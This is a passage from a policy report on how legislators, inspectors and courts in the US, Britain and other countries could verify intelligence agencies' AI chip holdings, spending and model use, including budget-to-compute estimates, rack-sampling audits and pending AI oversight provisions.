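The detailed spending amounts are in a classified Schedule of Authorizations. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* incorporates the schedule by reference, which gives the secret amounts the force of law. The schedule goes to the president and to the appropriations committees of both houses, and the president may publish parts of it only in narrow circumstances. Authorization sets what agencies may spend, but a separate appropriation has to provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its changes to classified defence programmes in another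 secret annex. Someone with access to both the schedule and the annex can compare what Congress agreed to buy with the agency's contracts and invoices.

Agencies can also redirect money after Congress has granted it. Reprogramming, or using funds for a different purpose within the same account, is one reason an approved budget may not match what an agency bought. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, records approved amounts on a baseline form so that committees can see later changes. The form must list any item of special congressional interest at the exact amount Congress stated. If a committee gave compute that status, it would be more likely to notice when money moved in or out.

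In 2026, the administration was reprogramming $800 million for AI chips to get computing capacity sooner while it waited for Congress to consider the $9 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The $9 billion was partly for facilities that could house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. Experts expected the agencies to need more money later.

The $9 billion is hard to trace publicly after that. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in extra funds, mostly related to the war against Iran. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) includes $12.1 billion for the Defense Department's "other classified programs" and separately asks for authority to fund intelligence activities. The $9 billion would fit within the $12.1 billion, but neither the letter nor the Congressional Research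 Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) mentions it. The latter found too little detail in the letter to tell whether the request duplicated parts of the 2027 budget. Several members of the House subcommittee on defence spending reportedly asked for more information at a closed hearing on 1 July.

Leading Republicans backed the June request and Democrats mostly criticised it, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, objected that the administration was splitting military funding among several kinds of bill and lacked clear plans for tens of billions it already had. An overseer trying to trace intelligence computers would have the same trouble, though Coons was not talking about them. The Senate's defence bill for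 2027 provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The public record doesn't show whether Congress has granted any of the $9 billion.

### What $9 billion would buy

An overseer can roughly estimate the number of chips from a budget, then use that number to estimate electricity use and computing work. These estimates depend on several assumptions, so a range is more useful than a single number.

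Suppose the agencies buy Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 Blackwell chips. HSBC's analysts estimated its price at about $3 million in 2024. It draws about 130 kilowatts, and Nvidia's specifications give each chip a top speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 30% to 50% of the top speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The buildings, power supply and cooling also have to come out of the $9 billion. The calculation is then:

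number of racks = budget × share spent on hardware ÷ cost per rack

FLOP = number of chips × top speed × fraction achieved × seconds

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of budget spent on hardware | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Cost per rack, including networking and storage | $4.5 million | $3.75 million | $3 million |
| Racks | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Chips | 72,000 | 115,000 | 173,000 |
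| Power drawn by the racks | 130 MW | 210 MW | 310 MW |
| Fraction of top speed achieved | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| FLOP in 90 days | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The shares and rack costs are guesses, apart from the $3 million, but they can be checked against Amazon's plan to spend $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts for its government cloud. That is about $38 million per megawatt, so $9 billion would buy about 230 megawatts, close to the middle case.

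The largest commercial AI data centres have about a gigawatt of computing equipment, so the agencies' purchase would be between an eighth and a third of the size of one of them. It would still be very large by the NSA's past standards. Press reports put the power capacity of the NSA's Utah data centre at 65 megawatts, less than a third of the size of the purchase in the middle case.

Over 90 days, the chips in the middle case could supply 150 times the compute needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. But the agencies could use all of it for one training run only if the chips were at one site or at sites joined by very fast links. Amazon keeps its Secret and Top Secret regions separate, and the agencies mainly wanted the new chips to run models that companies had already trained. The FLOP figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, although training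 at 8-bit precision could roughly double them.

The high case has more than twice as many chips as the low one. An estimate this rough can show whether an agency has the means to compete with a leading AI company, but it is too imprecise to reveal whether 20,000 chips are missing from a declaration. To find that out, overseers need to check delivery records and inspect the machines.

### Comparing the records with the site

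Electricity use provides an independent check on declared computing power, because chips draw power whenever they run. Suppose an agency declares 100,000 Blackwell chips at one site. They would fill about 1,400 racks and draw roughly 180 megawatts when busy. If cooling and other losses add a fifth, the site's meter should show close to 220 megawatts. Over a year, that would come to 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours and cost around $130 million at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. The overseer can ask who pays the bill and how much it is.

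If the meter shows only 100 megawatts, the chips may be idle, at another site or still on order. If it shows 350, there is other equipment in the building, perhaps older servers or custom code-breaking machines. The overseer can't tell from power use alone which explanation is right, but can use it to decide what to ask about. Readings over several months help, since a single reading may be taken during maintenance.

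Spending without matching power use often has an innocent cause. Even after getting the money, the agencies would have to wait a long time for Amazon and other providers to build secure data centres for the new chips, because companies can't quickly convert ordinary ones. An overseer should ask when each batch of chips is due and compare the answer with the agencies' long-term plans, such as the compute roadmap ordered by NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum. Power use without matching spending is more worrying. Another agency or a company may be paying, but if so, somebody should be able to produce the agreement.

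Inspectors can also sample the racks. Auditors usually test a list in both directions. They choose entries and look for the machines, to see whether the declared machines exist. Then they choose machines on the floor and look for them in the list, to see whether it is complete. If a fraction *f* of the racks is missing from the list, the chance that a random sample of *n* racks will include at least one of them is about

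1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the racks are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the sample needs to be about 300, which takes a few days to check even at a very large site. This calculation only holds if inspectors can choose freely among all the racks, so it doesn't help them find racks in a building they don't know about.

Accreditation records might help them find such buildings. Agencies are normally allowed to keep compartmented material only in accredited rooms, the SCIFs mentioned earlier, so a register of those rooms would cover most places where a highly classified computer could be. The 2026 act gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to plan a single system for tracking accreditation across the intelligence community and send the plan to the intelligence, appropriations and armed services committees. Congress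 wanted more transparency and less duplicated work. The text doesn't mention counting computers, but an overseer could compare the register with an agency's list of computing sites.

Overseers can also learn about computing power from building plans. The House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). The NSA's headquarters are on an Army base, so a provision like this might cover some of the agency's future sites, depending on the final wording.

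### Where the count goes wrong

An agency that rents all its AI chips from a cloud company can truthfully declare that it owns none. Its budget will show a contract for services, but the contract's value is a poor guide to compute. The NSA's $10 billion agreement with Amazon, for example, covers cloud services in general, not just AI chips. The number of chips a given sum provides also depends on whether the agency buys or rents them. On the middle assumptions above, the $800 million that the administration reprogrammed would buy about 10,000 chips and the buildings to house them, and the agencies could use the chips for years. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the same money would pay for about 23,000 chips for one year. The overseer can work out how much compute an agency rents from the company's invoices if they list the type of chip and the number of hours. The overseer should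 also ask how much capacity the agency has reserved, since it may pay for chips it hardly uses.

Some of the rented capacity may be outside the classified cloud. Former intelligence officials told reporters that agencies could work around the chip shortage by moving some problems to their unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets. Those networks use ordinary commercial data centres, so an inventory of only classified sites would miss that work.

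When several agencies share a facility, an overseer can count the same chips more than once or not at all. The CIA's original cloud contract, for example, served the whole intelligence community. If every agency declared all the capacity it could use, the total would be far too high, but if each declared only what it had paid for, spare capacity might go undeclared. The simplest solution is for the operator to declare each machine once, with its serial number and site, while the agencies declare the hours they used. The hours used plus the idle time should then equal the full capacity.

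Shared models also complicate an inventory. Section 6602 encourages agencies to share models, and a dozen agencies may each adapt the same model with different data. An overseer needs to list every adapted version separately, because testing the original doesn't show how the adapted versions behave.

Budget lines are hard to interpret when they don't name what they pay for. "Other classified programs" could include satellites, chips or both. Even a line with a public figure may be incomplete. The 2026 act authorizes $678,853,000 for the account that funds the intelligence community's management, plus a further sum listed only in the classified schedule. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Department also wants $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in 2027. Some of that might serve the NSA. Counting it all as intelligence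 compute would overstate the total, but leaving it out might miss machines that the agency uses every day. Purchase orders are more helpful because they have to specify what the supplier will deliver, and overseers can check them against the supplier's own shipping records.

Counting only the newest chips would also be misleading, because older ones remain useful for advanced AI. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, runs more efficiently on Grace Blackwell but can run on the previous generation too.

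An overseer cannot work out the computing power of custom code-breaking hardware from what the agency spent on it, because the hardware has no market price and much of the cost may be in the design. The overseer can still count the machines and compare their power use with the agency's records, but has to ask the agency's engineers how many keys the machines can test.

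## Who may look inside in the United States

Overseers need a legal right to question an agency's engineers. American law gives a version of that right to several bodies, whose powers differ considerably: two intelligence committees in Congress, a smaller group of congressional leaders, the committees that fund the agencies, a surveillance court, inspectors general, a privacy board and Congress's auditors.

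| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel an agency | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees | Chamber rules of 1976 and 1977; National Security Act | Subpoenas; control of the yearly authorization | A few dozen each |
| "Gang of Eight" leaders | National Security Act | None as a group | Usually none in the room |
| Appropriations committees | Constitution and chamber rules | Can refuse or restrict money; subpoenas | A handful on intelligence accounts |
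| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Binding orders | Legal advisers; may appoint outside technical experts |
| Inspectors general | Inspector General Act; separate laws for the CIA and the intelligence community | Direct access to staff and records; subpoenas for outsiders' documents | Auditors, investigators and some IT specialists |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Laws of 2004 and 2007 | None over agencies | About two dozen before 2025, a few of them technologists |
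| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Budget and Accounting Act, 1921, and later laws | Can sue most agencies for records, but not over foreign intelligence | Over 3,000, with more than 100 in a science and technology team |

None of these bodies publishes a count of the engineers it has cleared for intelligence work, so the last column is approximate.

### The committees that authorize and pay

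The intelligence committees have the broadest access. The National Security Act requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant plans and failures. This duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives an agency some room to tell fewer people or tell them later. The committees can subpoena documents and witnesses but seldom need to, because they write each agency's yearly authorization, which makes it risky for an agency to withhold information from them.

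Each committee drafts its own bill with a secret annex, and the two then negotiate a common text. In the statement on the 2026 act, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that secrecy prevented it and its House counterpart from publishing many of their final decisions on funding and policy. The committee's rules let any senator read the Senate annex, but reading it in a secure room is much weaker oversight than questioning the agency about it.

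A committee member who knows about a programme may still be unable to act on it. When the Senate Intelligence Committee met on 20 May 2026 to approve its bill for fiscal 2027, Ron Wyden had filed two amendments to the annex about activities that troubled him, though outsiders can't tell whether those activities related to computers. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that the amendments had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden wrote in his dissent in the committee's report that he had filed them five days ahead and could not recall the committee refusing to consider an annex amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. Martin Heinrich joined him in objecting to both the process and the activities.

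The appropriations committees have the most direct control over hardware, because agencies need the funding they approve to buy chips. Their defence subcommittees fund most of the intelligence community and decide how often an agency must return to request money. In the defence bill for 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee provided as discretionary spending, which Congress votes on every year, nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending. It did so to make the funding stable, and the money isn't known to include any intelligence computers. But the same choice would matter for a chip purchase spread over several years, because Congress could ask before each vote how the agency is using the chips it has already bought.

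### How special access narrows the circle

The president can withhold some covert actions from most members of the intelligence committees. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the United States hides its role. In extraordinary circumstances the president may report one only to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons, tell the other committee members that a restricted briefing has taken place, and review the restriction within 180 days. The eight normally attend without staff and can't discuss what they hear with colleagues, so if the briefing concerns an AI system, they have to judge it without help from anyone who knows how such systems fail.

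The legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. A code-breaking machine or a model that translates intercepts should therefore be reported to the full intelligence committees. But after 2001 the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, though this was plainly intelligence gathering.

Special access programmes limit what Congress can see, too. The Defense Department reports on its programmes each year to the armed services committees and the defence appropriators, but the secretary may waive normal reporting for the most sensitive ones. The department then has to inform only the chair and senior minority member of each of the four committees, which is at most eight of the 535 members of Congress. The intelligence community has an equivalent, called controlled access programmes,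 with separate access lists, so a member may be on one set of lists but not the other.

The Senate Intelligence Committee has had trouble overseeing space programmes, including satellites, because some come under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and others under Title 50, which covers intelligence. In its 2026 report, the committee complained of "siloes" between the two kinds of special access programme "that impede oversight." The defence committees have endorsed one-time admissions to some of the military programmes, and the intelligence committee holds a yearly briefing at which it expects to see all the compartments. The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so oversight of its computing could easily have the same gap. A committee might see only the part of a data centre that one budget pays for and mistake it for the whole.

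### The surveillance court and the lapse of Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who hear the government's surveillance applications, mostly in secret. For ordinary wiretaps in the United States, they approve each target. Section 702 of the surveillance act lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, under rules the court approves for a year at a time. These rules cover whom the agencies may target, how long they may keep the data and how analysts may search it. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, published by Mondaq, lists the permitted subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702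 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the judges did not review them individually.

An agency needs the court's approval before it collects data, and must report its own breaches afterwards. It would have to return to the court if it wanted a model to choose targets or search the data in a way the rules didn't allow. But the court has authority over a machine only because of the data it handles. The NSA gathers a great deal overseas under a presidential order that involves no court, and the judges would never review a machine that handles only that material.

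Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The repeal covered all of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to the Congressional Research Service. Collection continued, as an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said it would. Orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* notes that the FISA court keeps its oversight authority over them. The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, which allows the programme to continue until March 2027. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, points out that the court settled the legal question in 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply during an earlier gap in the law and lost.

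In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil-society groups objected to attaching it to the annual defence bill, and they want the government to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether the defence bill would include it. If Congress does nothing before the certifications run out, both the collection and the yearly review that informs the judges how agencies handle the data will be in doubt.

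### Inspectors general, the privacy board and the auditors

Inspectors general are the closest thing the United States has to resident inspectors. The NSA, the CIA, the Defense Department and the intelligence community as a whole each have one. They can question any employee and read any record in their agency, and can subpoena documents from a contractor or cloud company. The director or secretary above them may stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to Congress. Two of these offices produced the review that found gaps in the NSA's tracking of its AI.

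On 24 January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The offices kept their staff and legal powers, but using those powers probably now carries more personal risk. An inspector general who criticises a favoured programme knows that the president can dismiss them overnight and that a court may not reverse it. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, because there is no report when an inspector general decides not to open an inquiry.

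The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in worse condition. It reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. Its members hold clearances, and its 2014 and 2023 reports are among the best public descriptions of how Section 702 works. But it can only recommend changes, and Congress has barred it from covert-action information. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, leaving it with one member. A district judge ruled two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling. The Board probably still lacks a quorum at the end of 2026, since restoring it would take at least two Senate confirmations. Without a quorum, staff can finish existing work but the Board can't open new reviews.

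GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has far more technical staff than any of the other overseers but the weakest claim to examine intelligence agencies. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless they concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, agencies are to cooperate with GAO on many subjects, but intelligence budgets, sources and methods are generally reserved for the intelligence committees.

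GAO makes more progress when one of those committees asks for a review. In its 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee tells GAO to audit the intelligence community's help with vetting Chinese applicants for student and research visas. The committee also backs GAO's December 2025 finding that data on security clearances were unreliable. Both are questions about management rather than about what the agencies' computers do. A committee could also tell GAO to count an agency's chips, though the agency might resist and GAO couldn't sue it.

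### What the Senate's AI provisions would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would require reports on some subjects that Congress now hears about only if an agency raises them or a member thinks to ask. Title VII of the bill has eleven sections on AI. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3.

Section 705 matters most for oversight. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report to the two intelligence committees, within 90 days of enactment and every 180 days after that, on any "novel use" of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year. A use is novel if it has never appeared in the agency's inventory of AI uses, if it breaks a restriction in that inventory, or if it counts as "high-impact" under the executive branch's own policies. For each use, the director would describe its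 purpose, the hardware and software it needs, its risks and advantages, the planned safeguards, the tests done and still to do, and any extra cost. The reports, about a dozen in all, would be classified, and the requirement would end on 1 October 2032.

Senator Mark Kelly, who wrote Section 705, argued in a press release, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, that Congress has to understand how agencies use AI and build in safeguards "before problems arise". The section would help with that, but its definition of a new use depends heavily on the inventory. If an agency has listed "analysis of intercepted communications" as a single use, it can fit a great many systems under that heading without reporting any of them. A more detailed list would produce far more reports. An increase in scale doesn't count as a new use either, so an agency could run a familiar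 translation model on 50,000 chips instead of 1,000 without reporting the change. An agency could also think of a use and deploy it in the 180 days between reports, and nothing in the section obliges it to wait for the committees' reaction.

Section 702 of the bill concerns lethal targeting and is unrelated to the surveillance law of the same number. The director would have 60 days to examine the policies on using AI to produce or review intelligence for lethal strikes, and 90 days to examine the workflows. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, would study how advanced models could introduce bias or errors, where in the process the errors arise and how to catch them. After 180 days the committees would get a report listing the AI tools and describing their tasks, how much autonomy they have and whether a person must check their output before it goes out. The report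 would also have to cover whether users know a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. Section 706 would add a label that stays attached to AI output used in targeting and identifies the model, the task and a contact for questions.

Under this section, Congress would learn about particular systems in some detail, but from only one report, and a workflow reviewed in the spring may use a different model by the autumn.

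Section 703 deals mainly with agentic systems, meaning AI that itself chooses and carries out a series of actions on computers or data. An analyst has an account, a clearance and a place on certain access lists. An agent acting for that analyst needs some of the same permissions, and may combine material from different compartments when few people have access to all of them. The director would have a year to review whether the intelligence community's systems for identifying users and controlling access can handle agents, including whether someone can trace each action to the cleared person the agent was acting for. Until the review was finished, other departments couldn't use intelligence information in their agents.

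The director would then issue guidance. The section lists useful measures for it to cover: logs of every action and the inputs behind it, ways to reverse unauthorized actions, continuous monitoring, and documents describing which data an agent can reach. An overseer with those logs could reconstruct what an agent had done, but the director would only have to consider these measures. The agencies, however, would have to track incidents within 180 days through a common process. The section defines incidents as breaches of an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a search for the wrong person by an agent that worked perfectly might not count.

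The remaining sections are mostly about security. Section 701 sets up a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares threat information with AI companies, and section 704 gives outside researchers a secure place to test models with the vendors' consent. Section 707 funds research on how AI could escalate a conflict by accident, and section 708 funds research on hostile AI systems interacting with the agencies' own. Section 711 bans models that have generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, unless the agency adds safeguards or issues a waiver and tells Congress.

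Sections 709 and 710 both bear on inspection. Under section 709, the intelligence agencies would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. If the agreement provided for compute inspections, the agencies subject to them would be among the first in government to review it. Under section 710, the NSA would examine whether the government's process for deciding which software flaws to disclose can handle weaknesses in AI systems. It would also tell the committees how many flaws AI is finding and whether the faster pace of discovery changes the balance between keeping a flaw secret and disclosing it.

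### The House's version and what is law

The House committee put more emphasis on officials and accounts. Its bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community to advise the director and lead strategy. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, an earlier director appointed such an officer, but the post is not set out in statute and it is unclear whether anyone now fills it. The Senate's section 703 gives several tasks to an officer with the same title, so the two bills would fit together well. Overseers could ask this officer for a list of systems, but the officer would also be responsible for spreading AI through the agencies and so might be reluctant to report what had gone wrong.

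The House bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general the same law-enforcement powers as inspectors general of cabinet departments, including the power to make arrests and carry out search warrants. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, told a closed meeting in June that such powers "could have served as the missing institutional safeguard" in past intelligence scandals, by preserving evidence and exposing misconduct earlier. They would help in investigating a contractor who bills for chips that never arrive, but they would help less in an inquiry into whether a model works, because the inspector general can already demand the records but may lack people who can interpret them. The powers also would not protect an inspector general from dismissal.

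The provisions on money may be more useful. According to the House bill, the agencies' budget documents don't explain a "significant" amount of intelligence funding, and Congress gets too little reporting on it during the year. The bill would require a complete and accurate cost for every programme, project and activity. The House Intelligence Committee's summary also lists a ban on concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one part of the 18-agency community has ever received a clean audit. An overseer who checks computers against spending is therefore often relying on accounts that the auditors don't fully trust.

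Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the year's defence bill on 8 December, as Smith reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorization act as Division F. Congress passed the 2026 intelligence act in the same way. Until the new bill passes both chambers and the president signs it, the 2026 act's rules remain in force, including its duty to track how well AI systems perform. Negotiators can also drop provisions that only one committee wanted, as they did the previous year with the House's reforms of open-source intelligence.

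### Does anyone count the computers?

None of these bodies has a legal duty to count an agency's chips or measure its total compute, and there is no public sign that any does so routinely. They examine programmes, spending, data and complaints, and encounter compute incidentally. The appropriators see requests for hardware, but these show what an agency wanted to buy rather than what it bought. Section 705 would bring hardware into the committees' regular reports for the first time, but only for new uses of AI, which leaves out existing systems and most code-breaking machines.

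An older law comes closer to requiring an inventory. Since 2002, federal agencies have had to keep a list of their major information systems, including major national security systems, update it every year and make it available to GAO. Agencies don't have to report numbers of chips or FLOP per second, so the list may not distinguish a payroll database from a hall full of processors. GAO also can't sue for intelligence records. Still, an overseer with no other information could reasonably ask for this list first.

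Overseers are better at finding out what the machines are used for. The committees can ask for a briefing on any programme they know about, and inspectors general can compare the answer with contracts and logs. The surveillance court has the strongest authority over whether the work is lawful, but only for data within its jurisdiction. The Board used to cover some of the remaining counterterrorism work. Whether a system works gets the least independent attention. An inspector general could test a model, and GAO has people who know how, but no law requires either to test intelligence models regularly. The committees would mostly read about tests the agencies had run on their own systems.

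### Are the layers enough?

The agencies can argue that few parts of government answer to so many people. Two committees, the appropriators, a court and several inspectors general can all look at the same programme, and every added inspector is another person who might leak. The agencies can also point to the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications, which fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the court and Congress pressed the bureau to change its rules. The existing system produced those rules without an outside inspectorate. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on the Section 702 programme.

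The search figures are good evidence that overseers can change an agency's behaviour once they know what to measure, although the figures come from the FBI itself. The number of searches rose by a third in 2025, from 5,518 in 2024, but the Director of National Intelligence's office said it had "slightly increased".

Critics reply that overseers mostly know what the agencies tell them. Senators of both parties make this complaint, though selectively. Wyden called the 2027 bill "a dramatic retreat" from oversight, partly because it would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers of the CIA and the director's office, who advise on secret programmes. Cotton and four other Republicans complained in the same report that Avril Haines, the director under President Biden, had not told Congress about any changes in intelligence support for Israel. The surveillance court learned in 2009 that the NSA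 had misdescribed one of its systems to the judges, and CIA officers later searched computers that Senate investigators were using. Even an honest agency can fail to report a system if its own records have gaps.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument on compute, because the layers of oversight overlap much less there than they do for surveillance of Americans. Several bodies would notice a sharp rise in searches for Americans' messages, but it's hard to name one that would notice 20,000 undeclared chips. Either committee could start checking without a new law, by asking the NSA how many AI chips it has at one site and then sending two cleared engineers to count a sample of the racks.

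## Who may look inside in other countries

Overseers outside the United States don't routinely count an agency's chips either, as far as the public record shows. But several are independent of the agency and have powers that in the United States belong only to insiders or to a court with a narrow remit. The most important are approving an operation before it starts, searching the agency's systems without its help, and giving orders it must obey.

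| Country | Prior approval | Direct access to agency systems | Binding orders | Technical staff | Published work on AI or bulk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Minister, then a judge | Inspectors can demand it | Judges can refuse warrants; a tribunal can order deletion | Panel of six advisers | AI criteria and an assessment aid, 2025 |
| Netherlands | Minister, then an independent committee | Yes, for a separate review committee | Yes, from both committees, with limits | Technical member on the approving committee; specialists on the other | Ruling on five bulk datasets, 2022 |
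| Canada | Minister, then a retired judge, for the signals agency's main powers | Broad right in law, disputed in practice | From the retired judge only | In-house specialists | AI review opened October 2025 |
| Australia | Mostly ministers alone | Yes | No | Some in-house specialists | Preliminary AI inquiry, 2024, and a later inquiry |
| New Zealand | Minister; also a retired judge if the target is a New Zealander | Yes | No | Small office | AI research paper, 2024 |

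### Judges and technical advisers in Britain

A British minister can't authorise the most intrusive surveillance alone. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, must also approve the warrant. Officials call this the double lock. It also applies to bulk warrants, which let an agency gather communications or data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to it.

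The judges belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they considered 239 applications for bulk warrants in 2024 and refused one. Across all types of application, they refused 13 and asked for more information on 93. The low refusal rate could mean that the judges defer to the agencies, or that the agencies' lawyers know what the judges will approve. Most of the 93 queries led to a better explanation or a revised application, so the judges have some influence even when they don't refuse. They can also influence how an agency runs its computers, because an agency that mishandles data, as MI5 did in a case that became public in 2019, may not get its next warrant.

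Bulk warrants are broad, however. Each lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the data, and agencies list every available purpose in the vast majority of warrants. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the descriptions should be more specific. A judge who approves such a warrant learns why an agency wants the data, but may not learn which models will process it or on how many chips.

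Inspectors follow up on the warrants. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The law obliges officials to hand over documents and give access to systems on request. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner some of the department's assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the refusal and received the assessments in September 2024.

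The judges can turn to the Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes it as a group of academics, former spies and technical experts, and raises the question of whether six people are enough to scrutinise three intelligence agencies. In 2024 panel members joined inspections at all three agencies, MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and GCHQ. Britain therefore has outside computer scientists who regularly go into the agencies with inspectors, which an American committee would have to arrange for itself. They are advisers, though, and six of them can't test every model the agencies use.

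In spring 2025 IPCO (2025) published two documents on AI. The "Scope of Interest" defines which systems its inspectors should ask about. These include tools that help to prepare warrant applications, carry out surveillance, analyse the results or decide what to delete, as well as AI features in ordinary office software. The other document is the panel's aid for judging whether an AI model is proportionate. According to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*, it sets out questions for four stages of a model's life. At the concept stage, an agency asks whether it needs AI at all and how it will test and retrain the model. During development, it asks how much data it needs, how sensitive the data are and whether people will look at them.

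Both documents are about surveillance and privacy. They would cover a model that searches intercepted messages, but probably not a code-breaking machine or a very large training run on data that isn't about specific people.

The commissioner's next annual report, published in October 2026, found that GCHQ had lost track of USB sticks, hard drives and other portable storage numbering "in the thousands" (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). The commissioner had raised the underlying problems several years earlier, which shows that inspections can reach far into an agency but can also work slowly. GCHQ called the problem a fault in its records and said it had since acted on all the recommendations. Overseers should therefore be cautious about relying on an agency's own list of AI chips, although racks of processors are harder to lose than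 portable storage.

The same report found that GCHQ's method for discovering new suspects had failed on one unusual internet application. The method wrongly linked a small number of people to terrorism, and officers stopped five travellers at ports or airports, copied their devices and took their biometrics. The commissioner decided that GCHQ could not have foreseen the error. Inspectors can therefore trace harm to a method of analysis, at least after the fact.

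The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both houses, oversees the agencies for Parliament. It can examine policy, spending and some operations, but ministers may withhold sensitive information from it. In December 2025, the committee's *Press Notice* (2025) announced its latest annual report, which covers 2023 to 2025. People who suspect that an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can order the agency to destroy records.

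Judges and tribunals depend on agencies telling them the truth. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner found that MI5 had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, and the government plans to tighten oversight of the service, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) records that the prime minister, the home secretary, the High Court and the tribunal received a closed version of the report, and the public received an open one. A report on an agency's computers could also have closed and open versions.

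Funding is another weakness. The Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants, sets the commissioner's budget. It allocated £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough.

### Training data and Britain's bulk datasets

British agencies also keep collections such as travel records, telephone directories and passport details. The law calls such a collection a bulk personal dataset if it contains personal data about many people, most of whom are unlikely ever to interest the agency. From 2018 the agencies needed a warrant under the double lock to keep or examine one, even if anybody could download it, while companies, the police and other government departments needed no such warrant.

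The agencies argued that this held back their AI work. A machine-learning model must be trained on many examples resembling the material it will later handle. GCHQ's researchers used bulk datasets to build a tool that searches for key words in English and a foreign language at once, and MI5 uses labelled images to train models that spot firearms. Much of the best training material is public, including the text of billions of web pages. But an agency had to check each dataset for sensitive content before keeping it, which is slow, or even impossible, when the data are unsorted. Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of more than three months from identifying a dataset to getting a judge's approval for a new warrant. Its commercial partners could meanwhile train on the same data freely. The agencies said that the delay could make a model lose its advantage, or tempt them to train it on too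 little data.

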